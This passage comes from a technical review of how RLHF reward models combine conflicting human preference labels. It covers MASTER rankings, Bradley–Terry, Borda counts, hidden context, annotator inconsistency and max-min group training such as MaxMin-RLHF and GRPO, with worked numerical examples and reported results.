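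For 875 male tennis players ranked from matches between 2000 and 2018, the MASTER and Bradley–Terry rankings have a correlation of only 0.47, so they order more than a quarter of pairs differently. MASTER ranks Rafael Nadal above Roger Federer, whom he beat in 24 of their 40 matches, while Bradley–Terry ranks Federer higher. Only 7% of pairs of players ever met. Swapping two players who are next to each other in a ranking but never met doesn't change the number of agreements, so many rankings have the same total, and the smoothed start determines which one is chosen.

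### From a ranking to a reward

MASTER ranks a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. In a typical preference dataset, each prompt has its own two responses. MASTER reduces to a majority vote when applied to one prompt at a time, and with a single label it returns that label. It could do more where several annotators rank the same four to nine responses, as in InstructGPT's format, or where developers want to rank a fixed set of models.

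A ranking also doesn't show how much better one response is than another. Suppose one policy gives the best of three responses 90% of the time and the worst 10% of the time, while another always gives the middle one. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the first policy averages 2.8 and the second averages 2. If the worst response is harmful and has a reward of −10 instead, the first policy averages only 1.7, so the second is better, although the ranking is the same. In RLHF, the reward gaps also determine how far the language model moves from its reference model.

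A reward model may not preserve even the order of a combined ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues study rewards that are a weighted sum of a response's features. In their example, responses A, B and C have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A, so it can never rank B first, whatever the annotators prefer. They also cite a proof that fitting a linear reward with a convex loss, such as Bradley–Terry's, can produce a ranking that contradicts a preference every annotator shares.

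Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each response's reward and find the smallest total correction that respects unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as any cycles allow. To put B first, they use the feature value as the reward and add 1.001 to B's, which gives B a reward of 2.001 and C a reward of 2. This correction applies only to B, so a new response with the same feature value would still score 1, below C. They therefore propose a second method that also penalises the linear part of the reward for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of human deliberation with labels from individual annotators, they report 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than with a linear Bradley–Terry model.

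### Training on a smoothed sign

Another way to extend MASTER to unseen responses is to train a reward model directly on its smoothed objective. The training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})}{h}\right),$$

which approaches the share of labels that the model orders correctly as $h$ shrinks. At $h = 1$, this is the average probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the recorded choices. Favourable KL reweighting at $\lambda = 1$ minimises the negative logarithm of the same average, so over a whole dataset the two have the same best solution. Dr. DPO with its default setting is therefore a smoothed version of counting agreements, applied to the rewards implied by a language model.

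The resemblance explains both the strength and the weakness of these losses. As in favourable reweighting, a label that contradicts a large score gap has little effect on training, so a careless click on a lopsided pair does not do much damage. But the objective rises with the gap for any majority, whether 51–49 or 99–1. Only a limit on the scale of the rewards stops the gap from growing, and the final gaps need not reflect how strongly people feel. With a very small $h$, nearly all pairs have almost no gradient and training stalls, which is why Zhang and Chen lower $h$ gradually.

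### ResponseRank recovers magnitudes from the order of strengths

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds information about how strong each preference is. This information can come from signals such as how quickly an annotator answered, how strong they said the preference was, and how much several annotators agreed. The method uses only the order of these signals. It can restrict the ordering to comparable cases, such as answers from the same person, so that a generally fast annotator does not appear to have strong preferences about everything.

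ResponseRank is not free of a probability model, because it applies Plackett–Luce to the comparisons themselves. Let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the reward gaps between the chosen and rejected responses, ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest. The model adds an artificial last item with a score of zero and maximises

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + \dots + e^{s_k} + 1}.$$

With one comparison, this is $\sigma(s_1)$, the Bradley–Terry probability. With two comparisons, if the reward model gives the stronger preference a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the probability is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, it falls to 0.22. Bradley–Terry gives 0.64 in both cases, because it does not take into account which preference should have the larger gap.

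In simulations with informative response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry using 61–83% of the training data. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, using one randomly chosen annotation per comparison as the label. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, which contains different prompts and responses from MultiPref. The table shows average scores over 30 runs with 95% confidence intervals.

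| Source of the strength order | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 ± 1.0 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 ± 0.9 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 ± 1.2 |
| Random | 47.7 ± 1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 ± 2.0 |

Agreement was the only signal with a clear benefit. It draws on four annotations per comparison while the baseline uses one, but the extra annotations do not by themselves explain the gain. Bradley–Terry scored 0.4 points lower with the average of the four judgements as its target than with single labels, a difference well within chance. Response time did no better than random strengths, possibly because MultiPref's annotators also had to explain their choices, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

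Agreement is an imperfect measure of preference strength when tastes conflict. If two annotators clearly prefer A and two clearly prefer B, their agreement score is zero, just as it would be if all four preferences were slight. ResponseRank learns a small gap in both cases. A small gap may be a reasonable compromise for a single reward, but it does not mean that the annotators care little about the difference.

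The method is also sensitive to errors in the strength order, especially when the rankings are long. A ranking of two comparisons implies three pairwise statements, one of them about relative strength, while a ranking of four implies ten, six of them about relative strength. When the strength signals are accurate, longer rankings carry more information, and the agreement-based model improved as the rankings got longer. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the strength values, the version whose rankings averaged about 4.6 comparisons performed worse than Bradley–Terry, while the version limited to two comparisons was much more robust. They therefore used rankings of at most two comparisons in the response-time test.

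## When does the assumption of one shared ranking still fail?

Suppose 100 people from a large population each compare responses A and B once, and 70 choose A. This could happen because everyone prefers A but picks the wrong response 30% of the time, or because 30% of the population prefers B and nobody makes mistakes. In both cases, each vote independently goes to A with probability 0.7, so any given set of votes is equally likely under either explanation.

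A developer should treat the two cases differently, because the 30 votes for B are mistakes to discount in the error-prone population but record what three people in ten want in the divided one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no procedure can reliably distinguish such populations using single, anonymous votes. If a procedure answers "divided" with probability $x$ for the divided population, it does so with the same probability for the error-prone one, because votes from both follow the same distribution. Its error rate is therefore $1-x$ for the divided population and $x$ for the error-prone one. These rates sum to one, so at least one of them is 50% or higher, however many votes the developer collects.

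The Bradley–Terry model fits both the error-prone population and the divided one perfectly, so a method that detects problems by measuring how far the data diverge from the model finds none in either. MASTER's condition, that every annotator tends to prefer the better response, holds only in the error-prone population, but the votes alone are not enough to tell which population produced them.

Forcing people to choose can hide indifference, a third explanation for a 70–30 vote. If 40% of people prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and pick at random, A also gets 70% of the votes. Saravanan and colleagues show that a 70–30 vote is compatible with any share of indifferent people from 0% to 60%.

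### Asking the same person twice

Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. A person's two answers conflict with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$, or 42%, in the error-prone population and never conflict in the divided one.

| Population | Same person asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A and errs 30% of the time | 42% | 42% |
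| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0% | 42% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% pick at random | 30% | 42% |

The general rule compares the two columns. Let $p$ be one person's chance of choosing A, which may vary between people, and let $\bar{p}$ be its average. Two different people conflict with probability $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, and one person's two answers conflict with average probability $2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$. Subtracting gives

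$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

so the difference measures how much people vary in their lasting preferences. Repeats alone can't separate indifference from carelessness, since both make a person's answers vary. For that, annotators need a "no preference" option.

Ten repeated pairs without a conflict would be enough to reject the error-prone population, which would produce that result only 0.4% of the time. Most real populations lie between the extremes and need more data. In simulations with 512 single votes per comparison, Saravanan and colleagues used up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a "no preference" option. No developer will collect that much for every prompt. Developers could instead repeat a few labels on each of many prompts and average the difference. This would estimate how much disagreement lasts overall but would not identify which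 prompts cause it.

The calculation assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their preference. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make an error-prone population look divided. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reduced this risk by waiting three days and hiding the earlier choices. Its 68% agreement would be expected if each person had an 80% chance of picking their usual side each time. However, participants judged answers to their own queries, written with or without their own personal information, so the study has no rate of disagreement between people to compare with the 68%.

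A lasting disagreement can come from a misunderstanding rather than a difference in taste, because someone who always misreads the instructions in the same way will also give consistent answers.

### A small misfit can hide a three-way split

Bradley–Terry does misfit some divided populations, but the size of the misfit is a poor guide to the conflict. Consider again three equal groups who rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Every majority is two to one, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score. The KL divergence per comparison is

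$$\frac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{1/2} = 0.057,$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that predicts 50–50 for a 70–30 vote has a larger misfit, 0.082. A neighbourhood with a radius of 0.057 around that vote contains only majorities for A, so a developer might well consider this radius modest. Yet whichever of the three responses the model gives, a third of people get their first choice, a third get their second and a third get their last.

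A standard test of fit with 100 comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, would detect this cycle about nine times in ten. But the test needs repeated comparisons of the same three responses, which datasets with two responses per prompt don't contain. Splitting rankings into pairs also hides much of the conflict, since the divergence is 0.69 for a whole ranking but only 0.17 for its three comparisons added together. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that CoarsenRank fails when preferences differ strongly, but a small pairwise divergence does not show that preferences agree.

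### Hidden context and average utility

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and random lapses of attention. They prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, their average chance of beating another response. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a reward model that can give each response any score, and a small penalty on large scores. As in the earlier comparison of Bradley–Terry with Borda, the proof matches predicted win rates to observed ones, with a small correction for the penalty.

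A Borda count differs from average utility because it doesn't measure how much people care. For each person, it replaces a response's utility with its percentile among all the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are wealthier and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of users vote against it. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, average utility would fall by 0.4, but the votes would be the same.

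Since both cases produce identical data, no algorithm can tell from the comparisons which response has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, even for unlimited comparisons. They also show that, under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every response's utility. Ordinary carelessness could fit that description, but a response that some people badly need and others find slightly annoying does not.

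It is debatable whether average utility is the better goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. B won the earlier Borda count, in which 55 annotators ranked the responses A, B, C and 45 ranked them B, C, A. If the 55 claimed to rank them A, C, B, then A would win with 110 points, ahead of C with 100 and B with 90. Their false labels on B and C would be neither random errors nor sincere preferences, and they would be the majority of labels on that pair.

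To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They tested the method on Anthropic's data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, without including which was which in the model's input. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for both together.

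They also tested whether the models preferred harmful answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into giving such answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution reduced the 25.1% rate to 20.3% or 13.4%, depending on the version. It also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points from the standard model's 68.2%.

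This approach can flag contested responses, but it can't identify why they are contested. A 70–30 vote on one pair determines only the ratio of the average score gap to its spread, which is 0.52. The same spread could come from annotator errors or from lasting differences in preference.

### What annotator information can recover

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* what a developer would need to know to do better. They assume that people belong to types, each with its own reward function, and that the developer wants one model that maximizes average reward across people minus the usual KL penalty.

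Their argument for the average starts from the fact that adding a constant to all of one type's rewards does not change that type's choices. The constants can't be inferred from comparisons, so a method of combining rewards should give the same ranking whatever they are. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum does. Maximising the lowest reward of any type fails, for example, because the constants affect which type has the lowest reward. Giving each person equal weight is then the natural choice, though the proof does not require it.

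Anonymous votes are not enough to calculate this average. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B 78% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.25. The other 10% have a gap of −20, so they almost never choose A. The vote is 70–30 for A, but the average gap is $0.9 \times 1.25 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.87$, which favours B. If the minority's gap were −5 instead, the vote would be almost identical, but the average would favour A.

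Shirali and colleagues take this idea to its limit in one of their proofs. They multiply everyone's rewards by a large factor, shrink those people's share of the population by the same factor, and fill the rest with indifferent people. The average reward stays the same, but nearly every vote becomes equally likely to go either way. No fixed number of labels is therefore enough to recover the ranking by average reward.

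DPO ranks responses by Borda count, relative to the reference model, so the ranking depends on which responses the developer samples. In one example, there are two equally common types of people. One type gives responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward. DPO puts B first when C makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but puts A ahead of B when C makes up 4%. Such a small change can reverse the order because A and B are almost tied when compared directly, with 49.8% of votes for A and 50.2% for B.

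Borda rankings of real opinions can also depend on how often each answer comes up for comparison. Shirali and colleagues estimated group rewards for 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the comparison frequencies could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. The exact counts depend on the choice model they fitted to the survey answers to estimate the rewards.

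They also show that the Borda count can favour a compromise that few people want. One type of user gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another type reverses the rewards for long and short, and a third gives 1 to medium and 0 to the others. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium one wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each, so the Borda count ranks it first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a response that no group strongly objects to, and notes the classic criticism that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones. Some developers may want that kind of compromise.

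Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the chance that one person prefers the second response in both of two comparisons. Using the same comparison for both inputs gives $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$, from which they calculate the variance in $p$ and approximate the variance in the score gap. They add this second variance as a correction to DPO. This replaces the repeat test without asking anyone the same question twice, provided that the model's predictions extend to repeated comparisons. The correction is an approximation for moderate differences. It would not distinguish a minority gap of −5 from one of −20, because the minority would choose B more than 99% of the time in either case.

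With a label from every type on every pair, an exact method exists. For $m$ types with score gaps $d_1, \dots, d_m$ between A and B, the odds that all choose A rather than all choose B are

$$\prod_{u=1}^{m} \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)} = e^{d_1 + \dots + d_m}.$$

The unanimous pairs therefore give the sum of the gaps, and so their average. But the method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reaches the right policy must also discard those pairs. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices and a loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference models. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores makes use of the discarded pairs, but it requires training several models.

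The researchers tested the unanimous-pair method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's prompts and responses, with labels from three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training, and DPO improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison understates how many labels the method needs, because the researchers redrew the three labels for each pair until all three matched. Redrawing labels would never produce agreement among real annotators with firm, opposed views.

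*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still leaves open the question of when sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify the target a developer wants.

### Richer representations expose more conflict

A reward model scores responses through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents each response, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess loss, the log loss above its lowest possible value, into two terms. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost arises because no set of scores reproduces the win rates between responses with different embeddings.

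The split is exact for any mixture of annotators whose choices each follow Bradley–Terry. Let $\bar{p}$ be the true pooled win rate, $\tilde{p}$ its average over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish, and $\hat{p}$ the reward model's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p}\,\|\,\hat{p})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p}\,\|\,\tilde{p})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,\hat{p})\big].$$

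It works because $\hat{p}$ is constant over pairs that share an embedding, so averaging $\bar{p}$ over those pairs leaves $\tilde{p}$ and no cross term.

In the three-way cycle, an embedding that gives A and C the same features makes every visible win rate 50–50. The agreement cost is then zero, and the entire misfit of 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. An embedding that separates all three responses makes the cycle visible, but the scores still cannot fit it, so the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057.

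Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the agreement cost by adding up the log-odds of the win rates around each cycle of three responses. The sum would be zero if the win rates came from a single set of scores, and the lower bound grows with the square of the sum. As embeddings become more detailed, the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the frequency of cycles rises. This requires that each embedding keep every distinction the previous one made, and that predictions be no more extreme than the win rates visible through the embedding.

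Their experiments used synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size, which they take as evidence that the richest embedding can be a bad choice. The decomposition alone doesn't imply this. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction in a simpler one, its reward model can reproduce the simpler model's scores, so the best achievable loss cannot rise. A higher loss must come from something else, such as incomplete fitting or limits on the scores.

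The agreement cost also measures only conflicts that scores can't reproduce. It is zero for the 70–30 vote, whether the 30 people who chose B made a mistake or preferred it.

### What people disagree about

The taxonomy from Zhang, Wang and colleagues is the most direct evidence that much disagreement is not random. They identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and three of the researchers independently classified another 50 from each dataset. Response length was the most common cause. The table shows the percentage of disputed pairs for each of the other causes except errors in the responses.

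| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20 | 22 |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16 | 0 |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4 | 4 |
| Complying or refusing | 5 | 4 |

With 50 examples, a share of 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. For example, disagreement over safety refusals was common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

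Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than errors. Their evidence makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the annotators for their reasons or having them repeat their judgements. When two people disagree about whether a long or a short answer is better, length is a likely reason, but either might choose differently the next day.

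### When people have no settled preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether a label reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. It draws on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold or formed them on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

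The researchers looked for annotators who had scored two very similar items. They searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Scores run to 100 in both, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

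In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers attributed 25 to annotators having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to measurement faults and one to a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. These counts cover only pairs already selected for inconsistency. The classification also depended partly on the topic, since the researchers assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a generic greeting.

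PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts, each pair making essentially the same request in different words. Of 281 paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. With only three pairs, that percentage could depend heavily on the particular wording.

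Annotators with below-median inconsistency also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. This figure is the difference between the two halves of the pool, although the abstract describes it as the shift caused by filtering. If both halves rated equally often, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

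These results undermine the idea that inconsistent answers cancel out, but they do not show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the relationship may come from the scale. Filtering could then remove people who sincerely hold more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

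They accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They are concerned about answers that reflect no preference, or that depend on features such as wording and screen position. Consistency checks catch some of these cases, but they miss annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive, if each applies their own meaning consistently.

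### Errors that most annotators share

When most annotators make the same mistake, their votes look like agreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists two common mistakes: people judge longer answers to be more helpful, and they prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Suppose B is the better response but A is longer, and 70 of 100 annotators choose A for that reason. Every method then starts from a majority for the worse response, and the earlier score gaps for a 70–30 vote measure how strongly each method favours it. Worst-case KL reweighting narrows the gap but cannot reverse it at any $\lambda$, while favourable reweighting widens it. A large enough total variation neighbourhood contains majorities for B, but it also contains larger majorities for A, and the votes give no basis for choosing between them.

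Repeated labelling doesn't help either, because people who like long answers will probably choose them again. Correcting the bias requires information beyond the votes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests fact-checking, expert labels and evaluations that control for length. A developer who controls for length also has to decide how much of the preference for long answers is a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that annotators tend to favour longer responses overall but often disagree about the right length, so a uniform correction would also override some people's real preferences.

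Replacing human annotators with automated judges can introduce a new shared bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the automated judges were considerably more likely to choose responses that used a person's remembered information than the people themselves were. Adding more judges with the same tendency would make their verdict look more certain without making it more accurate.

### A single model still has to choose

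A developer who releases one model to everyone has to combine preferences. Shirali and colleagues accept this, and suggest that one policy for all may be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If the only information is a 70–30 vote for A over B and the model has to give one of them, choosing A is reasonable whether the other 30 people made mistakes or wanted B. Majority voting, the Borda count and robust reward models can still be useful even when the developer cannot identify the population.

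Whether disagreement comes from error or sincere preference affects how strongly the model should favour response A. A larger score gap corrects errors, but it also trains the model to give a sincere minority's preferred response even less often. With three or more responses, the order can also depend on the rule used to combine the rankings. For example, the Borda count and Kemeny's rule picked different winners from the same 100 rankings.

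When a prompt has several reasonable readings, the model can also ask what the user meant instead of picking one of the two responses, and users can say how long they want an answer to be. Saravanan and colleagues propose a simple rule based on their estimates: ask for more information when many people have no clear preference, personalise when lasting disagreement is high, and otherwise treat disagreement as noise. The developer still has to set the thresholds.

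Shirali and colleagues treat how to combine rewards as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They also argue that nobody should use the trained model as a record of what the population collectively values. Calling its output a recovered "true ranking" does this unless there is separate evidence that people share a ranking.

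## Can training for the worst-off group of annotators help?

If annotators fall into groups that want different things, a developer can model each group separately and then train the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Let $L_g$ be the average loss on the labels of group $g$, and $R_g$ the average reward that group $g$ gets from policy $\pi$. The two versions of the objective are

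$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \min_g R_g(\pi).$$

As with the worst-served annotator in Venkatesh and colleagues' method, no mixture of groups can have a higher loss than its worst member, so

$$\max_g L_g(\pi) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1.$$

Training for the worst-off group is worst-case reweighting over mixtures of groups. All labels from the same group get the same weight, so the method cannot upweight one careless click on its own, as it could if it reweighted labels individually.

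### Eighty people and twenty people

Suppose 80 people want one kind of answer and 20 want another, and a developer has two candidate policies.

| Policy | Reward for the 80 | Reward for the 20 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

Policy 1 has the higher average and would win a vote. Max-min picks policy 2, which gives each of the 80 people 4 units less than policy 1 does and each of the 20 people 3 units more. It would still pick policy 2 if the smaller group were one person in a hundred. If policy 1 gave each of the 20 people −20 instead of 2, its average would drop to 4, below policy 2's, but it would still win the vote.

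Shirali and colleagues point out that max-min depends on a constant in each group's rewards that cannot be learned from comparisons. For example, adding 5 to both of the smaller group's rewards changes the lowest rewards to 7 for policy 1 and 6 for policy 2, so max-min switches to policy 1. Policy 1 has the higher average reward with or without this change.

A developer could avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the reference model, which cancels the constant. Max-min then protects the group that gains least, which may not be the worst-off group. The constant doesn't affect the loss version, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score gaps, but that version is sensitive to noisy labels.

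### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first explains why pooled labels serve small groups badly. If the 80 people choose response A 90% of the time and the 20 choose it 20% of the time, the pooled share is 76%, which is 14 points from the larger group's share and 56 points from the smaller group's. The paper proves a lower bound on the mismatch between the pooled reward and a group's own reward. The bound rises as the group becomes more distinctive or supplies fewer of the labels.

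The paper calls this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But no single policy, including the max-min policy, can be ideal for two groups with different ideals. The theorem explains who loses from pooling, but it doesn't show that max-min is the right remedy.

Their method has four steps:

1. Start with one reward model per assumed group, and assign each annotator to the model that gives that person's choices the highest probability.
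2. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Score the current language model with every reward model, and find the group with the lowest average reward.
4. Take one reinforcement learning step to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 3.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data rewarded positive film reviews and 20% rewarded short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. Each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted, so the two were not really in conflict.

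The larger test used Tulu2-7B and three datasets, each with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. As the ratio of group A to group B rose from 1:1 to 10:1 in the first dataset, a single reward model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.6% on group A and fell from 70.4% to 42.0% on group B. Most of the fall had occurred by 2:1, when accuracy on group B was 48.8%. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

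| Training | Dataset 1, A | Dataset 1, B | Dataset 2, A | Dataset 2, B | Dataset 3, A | Dataset 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

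Group B does much better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward trained on skewed data, and group A loses little or nothing. However, MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from evenly split groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that row, it leads by 0.8 to 2.9 points in five of the six columns and by 8 points in the other. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results clearly show that a single reward serves a small group poorly, but they are weak evidence that max-min training helps much once the groups are balanced.

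Later work changes parts of this method. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) normalises rewards within each preference group, which should remove the arbitrary constants. *MPO* (2025) instead combines preferences in a post-processing step, arguing that MaxMin-RLHF has practical limitations.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest group loss directly, without a separate reward model. They assume that the developer knows which group each label came from, and they add the group's name to the prompt. Each training step draws a preference pair at random, so large groups come up more often. If the pair comes from group $g$ and has loss $\ell$, the group's weight changes to

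$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right),$$

where $N_g$ of the $N$ pairs belong to group $g$ and $\eta$ is a step size. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one, then updates the model with the pair's gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ cancels the advantage that large groups get from appearing more often.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.4 and 0.9. With $\eta = 0.01$, the second group's log-weight rises by an expected 0.005 per step relative to the first's. Its weight reaches about 62% after 100 steps and 92% after 500. In practice its loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, for example when training changes only the model's last layer.

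In simulations with two groups, the robust method had a lower worst-group loss than DPO. It also beat a simpler correction that weights groups inversely to their size. That correction has no effect when the groups are equally large but one is harder to learn.

The main test trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). It used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's log loss with a squared error around a fixed target gap. Over five runs, the robust version had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than plain IPO.

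The worst-served groups were the second and fifth. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so the worst-served group would not always be a minority. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that these two groups' answers were already harder for the base model to classify.

They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance. It also offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult. They propose a parameter that balances worst-case against average performance, but leave open how to set it.

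### How a small group can capture the choice

Because max-min ignores group size, a few careless annotators can have a large effect if they form their own group. Suppose 80 annotators choose A over B 90% of the time and 20 click at random. Overall, 82% of votes favour A, so ordinary training gives A a score 1.52 higher than B's. The random group's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap between the scores is zero. The larger group's loss is also 0.69 there, so max-min training sets the gap to zero and the larger group's clear preference for A is lost. Even one careless annotator in a separate group would have the same effect.

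Ramesh and colleagues' model takes the group's name as input, so it can learn a separate answer for the careless group. But that group's loss can never fall below 0.69, while the other group's can fall to 0.33. The careless group's weight therefore keeps growing, and most of the training effort goes to uninformative labels.

The reward version has a similar weakness. If one group's labels are random, a reward model fitted to them gives every policy the same score, so that group never gains anything over the reference model. The lowest gain across groups then can't exceed zero for any policy, and the KL penalty favours keeping the reference model unchanged.

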